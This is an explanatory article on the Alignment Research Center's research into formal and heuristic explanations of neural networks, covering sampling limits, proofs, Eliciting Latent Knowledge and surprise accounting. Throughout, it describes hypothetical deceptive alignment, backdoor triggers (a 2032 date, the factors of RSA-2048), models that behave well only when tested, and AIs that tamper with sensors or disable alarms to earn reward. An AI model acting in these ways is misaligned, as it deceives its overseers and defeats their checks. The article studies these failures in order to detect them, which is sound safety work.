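# Why an explanation weaker than the model can miss deceptive or catastrophic behaviour

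## Explaining a neural network's behaviour, and what makes an explanation competitive

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. An automatic process called training gradually adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs score well. A large network has billions or trillions of weights, none of them chosen by a programmer. Its developers can read every weight and still not know why the network behaves as it does, or what it will do on an input nobody has tried. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, hope to solve this problem with formal explanations, which are mathematical accounts of a network's structure that an algorithm, rather than a person, uses to check whether the network is safe. They believe such an explanation must be about as strong as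 the network it explains.

### Behaviour as an average

Call the trained network the model, M, and write M(x) for its output on an input x. The input distribution, D, is the set of inputs under consideration together with the probability of each, for instance the requests that people send to a chatbot in a given month. A behaviour is then anything that a scoring rule can measure on single outputs and average over D. If the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the model's accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a post from 2025, puts a catastrophe detector C in the place of that rule: a procedure that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The average

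E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

is the probability that the model does something catastrophic. Developers who could compute this number cheaply could train the model to push it down. (Building a good C is a hard problem of its own, since a model smarter than the detector might fool it.)

The average is taken over one distribution of inputs. If the inputs change after training or testing (a distribution shift), a one-in-a-billion input can become common. This matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well while it believes that its developers are training or testing it. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) writes that current AI systems are already aware of being evaluated, and that a model that simply wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned. Its test results would look like those of a model without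 that aim. "Believes" and "knows" here mean that the model's computation uses the information, even if that information never appears in an output.

### Sampling

The obvious way to estimate the average is to run the model on inputs drawn at random from D and take the mean score. This works very well for common behaviours. Ten thousand runs are usually enough to estimate an accuracy to within a percentage point, however complicated the model is.

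Rare behaviours are hard to find by testing. A behaviour with probability p per run appears on average once in 1/p runs, but the chance of not seeing it at all in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a one-in-a-million failure, that chance is 37% after a million runs and 5% after three million. So n clean runs rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only probabilities above roughly 3/n. A company whose model answers a billion requests a day would need about three billion clean test runs to be 95% confident of averaging less than one failure a day.

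Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, describe two further gaps in testing a model by sampling. Test results from one distribution may not hold on another, and some properties are hard to score. For example, testers can't measure a model's truthfulness by sampling unless they can tell its true answers from its false ones. Sampling also assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones, and a deceptively aligned model is the kind of model that breaks this assumption.

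### Proof

A proof covers every input, including those nobody thought of. It can't do this by testing inputs one at a time, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a method which treats the model as a black box can't feasibly check all texts up to even a modest length.

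So the proof has to use the weights. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, this problem is NP-complete, and exact methods can take exponentially long. Practical verifiers often compute bounds instead, which are ranges that certainly contain the true value but may be much too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a first layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Then y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But the simplest bounding method uses only the two ranges and ignores the fact that y₁ and y₂ share their inputs, so it gives a range of −4 to 4, twice the true width.

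Better methods keep track of the shared inputs and get this case exactly right, but they use more memory. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin switched to the simple method for parts of a network to save memory, the bounds changed by about 4 to 6 units in a four-layer network and by 750 to 790 in a six-layer one. Proofs do succeed on narrower questions, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed one for an image classifier.

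The trouble persists even when people understand the network well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that each network attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, and they used this to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Running the networks on all of the nearly 17 million possible inputs showed that their true accuracy averaged 99.92%. A proof that used some of the networks' structure needed about four million times less computation and guaranteed 95.3%. Cutting the computation by another factor of sixteen lowered the guarantee to 70.2%, and some of the short proofs guaranteed next to nothing.

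The networks were no worse in the last case than in the first, but the proof had to allow for more error from the parts it did not account for. To an observer those parts look like small random noise, but a proof has to assume that the noise combines in the most damaging way, and the worst case compounds from one component to the next. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* takes this as a sign that a lack of structure is, in general, very hard to prove. For example, gas released in a corner spreads through a room because nothing arranges the molecules to do otherwise, but proving this for an exact model of the molecules is a formidable task. ARC had supported the work of Gross and colleagues, and it concluded that guarantees of this kind are not a workable long-term goal for large networks.

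### Heuristic explanation

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, a formal account of a model's structure from which an algorithm can deduce a best guess about the model's behaviour. The guess is not certain and can be revised when someone points out more structure. Where the explanation gives no information, the algorithm needs a default assumption. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, if we know the probabilities of events A and B but not how they relate, we estimate the probability of both happening as P(A) × P(B).

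Prime numbers show how an estimate that presumes independence can work and how it can fail. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If we presume that x and x + 2 are prime independently, the chance that both are prime is about one in 85, so we should expect about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning predicts about one pair of primes of the form (x, x + 1), but there are none, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. The estimate drops to zero once somebody notices this, but the original arithmetic was correct and gave no sign that a fact was missing.

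Christiano, Hilton and colleagues write such estimates as G(X | π), where X is a precisely defined quantity, π is the explanation (not the number 3.14...), and G is the estimator, the algorithm that estimates X using π. For example, let X be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no information about the digits, G counts each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and estimates 20 × 4.5 = 90. If π includes a proof that the first of these digits is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. If π also includes a proof that the second is 4, the estimate returns to 90. With all twenty digits in π, G gives the exact answer, 78.

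Unlike a proof checker, which accepts, rejects or returns no verdict, G always returns a number. That number is only as good as π, because G is meant to take arguments into account, not to discover them. No general-purpose G exists yet. Christiano and colleagues listed the properties that a reasonable one should have but knew of no algorithm with all of them, and the 2024 paper still calls the search an important and difficult open problem. People can build one by hand for single cases, as ARC did for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. ARC estimated the noise where the proofs had assumed the worst case, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

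For safety, the quantity of interest is G(E[C(M(x))] | π), and a good explanation can estimate it far more efficiently than sampling can. Suppose, as in an example from the Alignment Research Center, that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds on one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can measure the three conditions separately with about three million runs in total.

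Now suppose the model contains a mechanism that makes all three conditions true whenever a certain phrase appears, but π omits this mechanism. G will still treat the conditions as independent and return 10^−18. If the phrase appears in one input in a million, the true probability is at least 10^−6, a trillion times higher.

### Two demands in one word

An explanation is competitive with a model if it contains the knowledge that the model uses, and if finding and using the explanation takes about as many resources as training and running the model.

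Either demand is easy to meet alone. A table of the model's output on every possible input would leave nothing out, but nobody could ever compute it. An empty explanation needs no computation because it contains nothing. The first demand, to capture "everything the model knows", need not require the table. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says an explanation should capture all the structure the model learned in training but can omit the endless unstructured detail of its behaviour. The estimator can fill in that detail more finely as it uses more computation.

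Alignment Research Center researchers ask that the explanation be no longer than a fixed multiple of the model's size, and that finding it take about as long as training. If it took exactly as long, the total cost would double, which the post calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe. Christiano is stricter about how the cost grows than about its total, and says he is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training.

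Neither demand requires that people be able to understand the explanation, which may be as large and unreadable as the model. This separates ARC's work from most interpretability research, which tries to make networks' inner workings intelligible to people. When asked what an explanation of a chess-playing network would look like, Christiano answered that it should let an algorithm predict how often the network wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games out, though it would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person.

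ARC argues that an explanation containing less than the model knows leaves part of the model unexplained, and that this part can contain all the mechanisms behind deceptive or catastrophic behaviour on rare or adversarial inputs (inputs someone has searched for to make the model fail). A safety check that relies on an explanation therefore deserves trust only if the explanation contains the knowledge the model uses.

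### ARC from 2021 to 2026

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, as a visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). That December, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem behind ARC's later work, which is how to find out what a model knows when, for instance, someone has tampered with the cameras whose pictures it predicts. The paper on the presumption of independence followed in 2022. Late that year, in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC divided its plan into formalising explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular case of a behaviour has the explained cause, and named finding them as the main technical risk. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists later work, including surprise accounting (a way of scoring explanations), a theory of hidden backdoors in models,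 and experiments on rare outputs of small language models. Christiano had left by April 2024. During 2025 ARC narrowed its aim to beating random sampling, guided by a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle, and turned to much simpler networks, many of them with random weights. In 2026 it opened a public contest to improve its estimation methods for such networks, and Christiano returned as executive director, while Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. He put the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%, and called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan if they do.

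## Why a reporter must know what the predictor knows

ARC's demand that an explanation contain the model's knowledge grew out of the older problem of getting truthful answers from a model that knows more than the people asking. Christiano and colleagues pose this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault.

### The diamond in the vault

The vault holds a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well, so an AI does. The AI's core is a predictor, a model trained to predict what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in a sample of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the vault carries out the sequence that this second model scores highest.

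The score depends only on the video, so a plan that keeps the thief out may score no better than one that lets the thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. A stronger search is more likely to find plans that fool the camera. Extra cameras help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a clever enough plan could defeat them all, and partly because owners are already in a dangerous position if they must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

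The predictor, however, must have taken the tampering into account, or it could not forecast what the camera will show once the camera has stopped showing the room. This knowledge is latent because the predictor outputs only a video of a diamond. If the owners could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", they would reject the plan without needing to learn how the tampering works.

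The 2021 report lists signs that a model knows a fact, but doesn't formally define knowledge. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, and that feature should improve the model's score in training. The fact should also have visible effects that people roughly understand, and the model should be able to predict how people talk about it. Christiano and colleagues treat these signs as strong evidence of knowledge, though a model might know something without showing all of them.

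### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter is an extra output that developers attach to the predictor to answer questions, and it can read the predictor's internal computation. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the right answer, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They then hope that the reporter stays honest in harder cases.

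To see how this hope could fail, suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire, with arrows and probabilities that specify how each variable depends on others. Real predictors are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method if it fails in even one plausible case.

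The owners want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space recording what is there, while people have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up the corresponding human value.

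Another reporter, the human simulator, takes nothing from the predictor except the video. It works out what a person would believe after seeing that video and the list of actions. If a stands for the actions, v₁ for the video so far and v₂ for the predicted video, the direct translator reports

P_predictor(diamond in vault | a, v₁)

and the human simulator reports

P_human(diamond in vault | a, v₁, v₂).

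In the training cases, people can see what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score. Training therefore doesn't favor the direct translator. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, training can favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and so matches the labels better.

Harder training cases, the natural remedy, penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer but not one that imitates a more thorough observer. Suppose one person operates the vault and tries to fool another who watches, and the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. The operator supplies the correct label, so a reporter that imitates this observer is now penalized. A reporter that imitates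 an observer who checks all hundred flaws gets the answer right and again matches the direct translator on every training case.

Even the tireless observer knows only what people know. Suppose the predictor has learned that certain harmless-looking conditions corrupt computer memory through a transistor effect that physicists have not discovered, and the search finds a plan that uses this effect to take over the camera. The observer checks for all hundred flaws, finds none and says that the diamond is safe, and the reporter gives the same answer.

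| What happens | Direct translator | Reporter that imitates a tireless observer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief covers the lens in plain view and takes the diamond | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes over the camera through flaw 9 | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes over the camera through the unknown transistor effect | Gone | In the vault |

The mistake in the last row is systematic, because this reporter fails whenever the predictor foresees a theft that relies on something the reporter cannot represent. The search also steers the vault towards such plans, because they look safe on video and the reporter does not flag them. High average accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of how the reporter will perform on the plans that the search selects.

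People might try to learn the missing physics with help from AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues see a problem with this even if the assistants are honest. The predictor gained its knowledge through training, which adjusted its weights until its predictions were accurate, whereas science advances through steps that people understand. Nothing guarantees that the two reach the same knowledge at a similar cost. For example, a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. If the whole budget is only a little more than the cost of training the predictor, people get the best picture of the world that they can both understand and afford, and the reporter fails wherever the predictor's picture goes further.

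Even if people could adopt the predictor's own picture of the world, that picture might have no variable for diamonds. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code. Every fact about the diamond follows from the code, but somebody still has to work out which part of the simulation is the diamond. So a truthful reporter needs both the predictor's knowledge and a way to translate it into human concepts.

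"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalties that would push training towards the direct translator, and gives a counterexample to each. A penalty on size can favour the human simulator if the predictor is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a whole human view of the world, but its size stays fixed, while the direct translator may grow with the predictor. A penalty on thinking time can fail when a cautious robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will clearly believe the diamond is safe, though the theft is still uncertain. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop there and say "safe". In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some method solves the problem in the worst case.

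### Informed oversight and universality

Christiano had encountered the same requirement years earlier, in work on what he called informed oversight. A supervisor who scores the actions of an AI in training has to know everything the AI knows about how good each action is. Even a supervisor who is more capable overall may lack some of this knowledge. If the supervisor asks for an original story, it may give top marks to one copied from a book that the AI has come across and the supervisor has not. This gap becomes dangerous when the stakes are higher. An AI rewarded whenever its owner's network appears to be free of intruders can earn the reward by disabling the alarms.

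Christiano argued against rejecting every action that the supervisor doesn't understand. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so developers who forbid them will lose out to developers who don't. Every action also has some consequences that the supervisor doesn't understand. Having the AI explain each action may not solve the problem, because part of what it knows may come from complicated regularities across its training data, which such an explanation doesn't convey.

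Universality was his attempt to say precisely what "knowing everything the AI knows" means. Write E_A for the supervisor's expectations, E_C for the expectations that one could reasonably attribute to the AI's computation C, and E for our own. The supervisor dominates C if

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple enough fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. For example, if we hear that the supervisor estimates some quantity at 3 and the AI estimates it at 7, we still expect it to be about 3. A scheme for building supervisors is universal if, for every computation C, the supervisor it builds dominates C.

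An observer can attribute expectations to an AI based on its behaviour, even if the AI never states them. For example, if a chess program avoids a line of play, an observer may infer that it expects to lose there. The definition requires the supervisor to do better than every reasonable attribution of this kind, because an AI that hides something would not report it when asked.

Let U(a) be the true value of action a, and let the supervisor reward a with E_A[U(a)]. If the AI chooses a over b because a earns more, the supervisor expects a to be better. We trust the supervisor over the AI, so we also expect a to be better, and nothing the AI knows could change our minds. Without dominance, this last step fails because the AI may know what is wrong with a. The argument depends on our trust in the supervisor, which could be misplaced. Christiano also left "reasonable" attribution informal.

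Universality also doesn't cover some bad behaviour. A model might behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. Those factors never appear in training, and the model may never compute anything about how it would respond to them. A supervisor who knows everything the model currently knows would find nothing wrong. But the condition is still in the weights, and finding it requires working out what those weights would do on an input the model has never received.

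### From reporters to explanations

The Alignment Research Center no longer pursues most of the approaches in its 2021 report and came to see formal explanations as the most promising way forward. The idea already appears in an appendix to that report. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven, and the direct translator and the human simulator both give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator does so because something inside the predictor links the diamond's position at one minute to its position at the next, while the human simulator does so because it searches for a story that people will find consistent.

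An explanation that traced this consistency to its source could distinguish the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues suggest that, in the simplest case, it might identify one neuron for "diamond in room at ten minutes", another for "diamond in room at eleven minutes", and a large weight between them. The crudest explanation they consider is the observation that the pattern holds when everything is run on many inputs. That would fit both reporters equally well, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

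ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* goes further by doing without a reporter that answers questions. It starts from the predicted videos, in which several cameras agree, across millions of pixels, on a diamond that keeps its shape and place. The predictor produces this pattern partly because its developers trained it to match reality, but the same reason applies to the videos it predicts after a theft. ARC wants an account of how these particular weights turn these inputs into this pattern, so that an algorithm can check whether the diamond appears for the usual reason when the predictor is given a new input.

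An explanation must capture what the predictor knows, just as a reporter must know it. Suppose the predictor forecasts the same video of a diamond for two inputs. In one case the diamond stays where it is, and in the other somebody exploits the transistor effect to steal it. If the predictor knows the difference, it reached the two forecasts by different routes. An algorithm can tell the cases apart if the explanation includes the point where the routes diverge. If the explanation covers only the steps they share, such as the last ones that draw the diamond on the screen, it applies to both cases and leaves the theft unexplained. Nobody can say beforehand where the routes will diverge, because a plan to fool the cameras could exploit anything the predictor has learned, so the only safe general rule is to include everything it has learned in the explanation.

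A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 says it reached this rule while thinking about models that use tools. Suppose a model solves most of its problems by running Python code and searching the internet. A full explanation of its success rate would have to say why the Python interpreter works and what is on the internet, which nobody can read off the model's weights. ARC concluded that the most it could hope for was an explanation that would "know as much as the model knows" about such things, and that this would be enough to catch both tampering and deceptive alignment.

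He also gave an example of an explanation that leaves out too much. In it, the cameras will show a diamond because the AI guarding the vault is very competent and aims to make them show one. Every step is true and the forecast is right, but the explanation fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the pictures. Such explanations are hard to avoid altogether. Most people expect to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and filling the shelves is their job, without any idea where the food comes from. A fixed limit on these shortcuts would be arbitrary. ARC's rule sets the limit case by case. If the model works out how the diamond will come to appear on screen, the explanation has to include that reasoning.

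The researcher never saw how to make this precise. A success rate depends on facts about the world, some of which the model has wrong or doesn't know. If the model relies on a faulty interpreter and doesn't know about the fault, an explanation limited to what the model knows will overestimate the model's success. This gap in the rule matters less for deception than for accidents. A model can't plan around a fact that plays no part in its computation, so the explanation should contain the knowledge behind any deliberate deception. But the vault argument gives no assurance that an explanation of this strength would reveal harm the model doesn't foresee.

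### What a reporter can do and an explanation can't

A reporter answers in human terms, so its owners can ask anything about a plan without first defining theft. The estimator G can only estimate quantities that somebody has defined exactly. To estimate how often the diamond is in the vault, it needs somebody to specify which of the predictor's variables make up a diamond. If the owners instead define a catastrophe as a predicted video in which the diamond is missing, then with a perfect explanation G would correctly estimate that catastrophes are very rare, even if thieves stole the diamond every night and rigged the camera to hide it. Adding knowledge to the explanation wouldn't help, because the fault is in the catastrophe detector. ARC's question about the "usual reason" is a way around this problem, because it needs examples in which the diamond really was safe but no definition of a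 diamond.

An explanation covers the whole input distribution, including inputs that nobody has run. A reporter for a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 could truthfully answer every question about every training case without revealing this. An explanation that includes the trigger lets G estimate how likely the trigger is and what follows from it. The human simulator is a danger because the reporter is trained on human judgements, whereas developers could score an explanation on how well it accounts for the model.

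A reporter and an explanation also differ in why they might lack the predictor's knowledge. A reporter attached to the predictor can read everything inside it. The human simulator has access to the predictor's knowledge but doesn't use it, so the difficulty is getting training to pick a reporter that does. An explanation is a separate object that some algorithm has to find, and it lacks whatever the algorithm misses. The vault example shows where gaps in knowledge do damage in both cases, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can find an explanation without such gaps.

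Christiano and colleagues don't require a reporter's answers to include everything the predictor knows. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain tipped the balance towards 7. A reporter that attributes the answer to chance is acceptable, because people had no better explanation in mind. Now suppose she asks for the capital of France, and the machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts and make him say "Paris". A reporter that says he learned it at school is clearly wrong. The reporter therefore has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all others, but may describe all the others as something beyond human understanding. This makes its answers much simpler but its task not much easier, since any piece of the predictor's knowledge could be the one that makes the ordinary explanation false.

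### If no classifier can tell the difference

So far the argument has assumed that the model contains a difference to find. In a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano examined that assumption by comparing two conjectures. Call an action good if the model predicts that it will keep people safe, and bad if the model predicts that it will tamper with the sensors so that people merely appear safe. The conjectures are:

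- **Tractability of explanation:** an algorithm can efficiently find explanations specific enough to separate good actions from bad ones.
- **Tractability of discrimination:** an algorithm can efficiently find a classifier that separates them.

As a simplified example, imagine a single neuron that is active whenever the model predicts that a person will be in front of the camera. Anyone who finds this neuron can explain why faces appear in the predicted videos, and can also classify the videos, since the neuron is inactive when the face is faked. The hard part of both tasks is finding the neuron. Christiano expects the same to hold when the information is spread over many neurons in a complicated way.

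If the second conjecture is false, developers could not train a reporter to say whether people are safe, even with a perfect label for every case, however complicated. Christiano writes that "eliciting" would be the wrong word, because there is a deep sense in which the model doesn't know that it is tampering. This fits the signs of knowledge in the 2021 report. If some usable feature of the computation reliably tracked the tampering, an efficient classifier could use it to detect the tampering, so if there is no such classifier, there is no such feature.

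A model that doesn't know in this sense would be no safer, because the search picks actions by how their predicted results look. It will pick a bad action that looks good whether or not anything inside the model marks the action as bad. Christiano expects such actions to outnumber good ones as keeping people safe gets harder, for example because hostile AI systems grow more sophisticated. Any method that relies on a powerful search would then have to distinguish actions that only look good from those that are good.

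The second conjecture could also be true without solving the problem. Developers need labelled examples of tampering to train a classifier in the standard way, and people can't label tampering they can't recognise. Explanations appeal to ARC partly because they might not require such labels, if an algorithm can learn the usual reason from safe cases alone.

Prime numbers are again a useful example. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. This gives a quick test for primes. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. So a number can pass for every a either because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number, and the result alone doesn't show which.

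The steps of the calculation distinguish the two reasons for passing the quick test. To raise 2 to the power 560, a computer can find 2³⁵ and then square the result four times, keeping only the remainder on division by 561 at each step. The remainders are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. When n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave a remainder of 1 on division by n. The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 561, so 561 can't be prime. The quick test can produce these intermediate steps anyway, so a classifier that reads them can separate the two reasons with almost no extra computation.

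If there were no fast way to tell primes from Carmichael numbers, that would be a strong counterexample. In 2022 Christiano had no convincing counterexample to either conjecture, and no strong argument that either holds in the worst case. He planned to work on discrimination first, since he thought an argument for it would probably also suggest one for explanation. Mathematicians found the better test for primes because they understood primes, and Christiano wanted to know whether an algorithm could get from the weaker test to the better one mechanically.

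## How rare behaviour hides in what an explanation leaves out

An algorithm that searches for explanations needs a score to compare them, and it tends to leave out whatever doesn't improve the score. In the vault example, omitting one fact was enough to hide a theft. Under the obvious ways of scoring, a search would tend to omit such a fact, because a rare behaviour contributes almost nothing to the score.

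### The argument in five premises

ARC makes its case against weak explanations in pieces, across several posts. The whole argument has five premises:

1. The search scores explanations by how well they account for the model on typical inputs.
2. A behaviour that appears on very few of those inputs barely changes the score.
3. The model has learned something in training that makes it behave harmfully when a certain trigger appears.
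4. The explanation that the search returns doesn't contain this knowledge.
5. Once the model is in use, an adversary or a distribution shift makes the trigger common.

A safety check based on the explanation can therefore pass a model that later causes harm often, even if everything in the explanation is true.

Premises 1 and 2 make premise 4 likely but don't guarantee it. If the mechanism behind the rare behaviour also contributes to ordinary behaviour, a search might find it anyway.

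For premise 5, Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The trigger may never appear in tests run before then, but on 1 January 2032 it appears in every input that reveals the date. An adversary can also make triggers more common in use than in testing. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the developers had. Even if the inputs don't change, a rare failure may first appear in use, because a model usually runs for much longer in use than in training.

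*Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. An explanation of its accuracy that omits this condition will predict the same accuracy whether or not the model believes it is being trained.

### Surprise accounting

Premises 1 and 2 depend on the score. The Alignment Research Center proposed one in 2024, called surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The formula is

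total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the things about the model that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if we knew only the explanation. The lower the sum of the two, the better the explanation. Listing every output doesn't guarantee a low sum because the list itself adds bits, and neither does a short explanation that leaves the behaviour unlikely.

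The worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed into two halves, and a final gate joins them. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise given the explanation (bits) | Total (bits) | Inputs expected to give FALSE |
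|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 64 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 56 |
| Also, the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely on each input, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate gives FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE. This happens a quarter of the time if the inputs are independent and each is FALSE half the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR raises the chance of TRUE to 75%. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and removes more than half of the total surprise.

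The next explanation compares the two halves wire by wire. In each pair of corresponding wires from the inputs, exactly one has a NOT gate, so the two wires always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. On all later wires, the two halves have NOT gates in the same places. If one of the partner gates above the input wires is an AND and the other is an OR, their outputs are also opposite, but if both are the same kind, the correlation disappears. An observer who has noticed nothing about the gates treats each case as equally likely, so the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and then −0.125. The final OR gate therefore gives FALSE with probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 22%.

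That explanation describes real structure, and its claims about the NOT gates are all true, but it still predicts the wrong output on 56 of the 256 inputs. It also barely improves the total, since checking 15 pairs of wires adds 15 bits and saves 15.08. A search that kept only steps with an immediate net saving would have kept this one by just 0.08 bits. Yet the last explanation depends on it. Combined with the fact that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other, the NOT gate pattern implies that the two halves always compute opposite values. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always TRUE.

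Someone who judged these explanations by their totals alone would see a fall from 256 to 107 and might reasonably think that most of the explaining was done. They could not tell from the total that one more pattern would change the predicted output on dozens of inputs.

In practice nobody can check every input, so the Alignment Research Center suggests starting from a sample. Suppose tests show only that the circuit gives TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. The best explanation of this is probably still the 23-bit one, which implies that the circuit gives TRUE on every input. The main attraction of the method is that an explanation found from typical inputs can be used to work out what happens on rare ones.

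The 23-bit explanation works here because the same structure governs all 256 inputs. Suppose a few added gates force the output to FALSE on a single input. The circuit still gives TRUE on more than 99% of inputs, and the explanation still looks excellent, but it is now wrong about that input. If an explanation allows for one FALSE without identifying the input, that uncertainty adds about 9.4 bits over all 256 inputs. Naming the input takes 8 bits. A complete account therefore saves at most 1.4 bits, and describing the extra gates could easily take more than that.

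Surprise accounting has to explain the circuit it is given, unlike older methods that look for the shortest description of a set of data. Given the circuit's 256 outputs, such a method would replace the circuit with one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Explaining the actual circuit is an advantage for safety, because a simpler replacement that matches the model on typical inputs may not contain the model's triggers. But the score can still give very little weight to one part of the circuit.

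### What a trigger is worth

The same arithmetic applies to a large model. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, whenever a certain trigger appears. An explanation that omits the trigger but has the right overall rate, p, pays on average

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits per input for not knowing when the behaviour will come. For p = 10⁻⁹ this is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ bits. If describing the trigger takes 1,000 bits, the description pays for itself only after about 32 billion inputs.

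Assuming that the explanation has the right rate is generous, but dropping the assumption changes little. If the explanation puts the rate at 10⁻¹⁸, a billion times too low, omitting the trigger adds about 6 × 10⁻⁸ bits of surprise per input, and the break-even point falls only to about 17 billion inputs. Surprise grows with the logarithm of the error, so an estimate a billion times too low adds less than twice as much surprise as the correct one.

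The third explanation of the circuit left about 0.36 bits of surprise per input, eleven million times as much as the trigger adds. If an explanation of a large model left that much surprise about ordinary behaviour, removing one ten-millionth of it would improve the score more than fully explaining the trigger would. A search with a limited budget will therefore keep working on ordinary behaviour.

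These figures are averages, and a sample of a billion inputs could easily not include the trigger. In that case, an explanation that described the trigger would score 1,000 bits worse than one that left it out.

The result also depends on how many inputs the score counts. The circuit's score counted every possible input once. If a score did the same for the 10⁴⁷ or so texts of ten tokens, any behaviour that covered a billionth of them would be well worth describing, but nearly all of those texts are gibberish that no user would send. The number of bits the description needs is also uncertain. The final OR gate needed only one bit because the calculation assumed that AND and OR were equally likely. The Alignment Research Center calls that choice somewhat arbitrary, and there is no agreed way to make it for a large network. The Center also describes surprise accounting as still an informal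 framework with many missing details. The rough size of the break-even point therefore matters more than its exact value.

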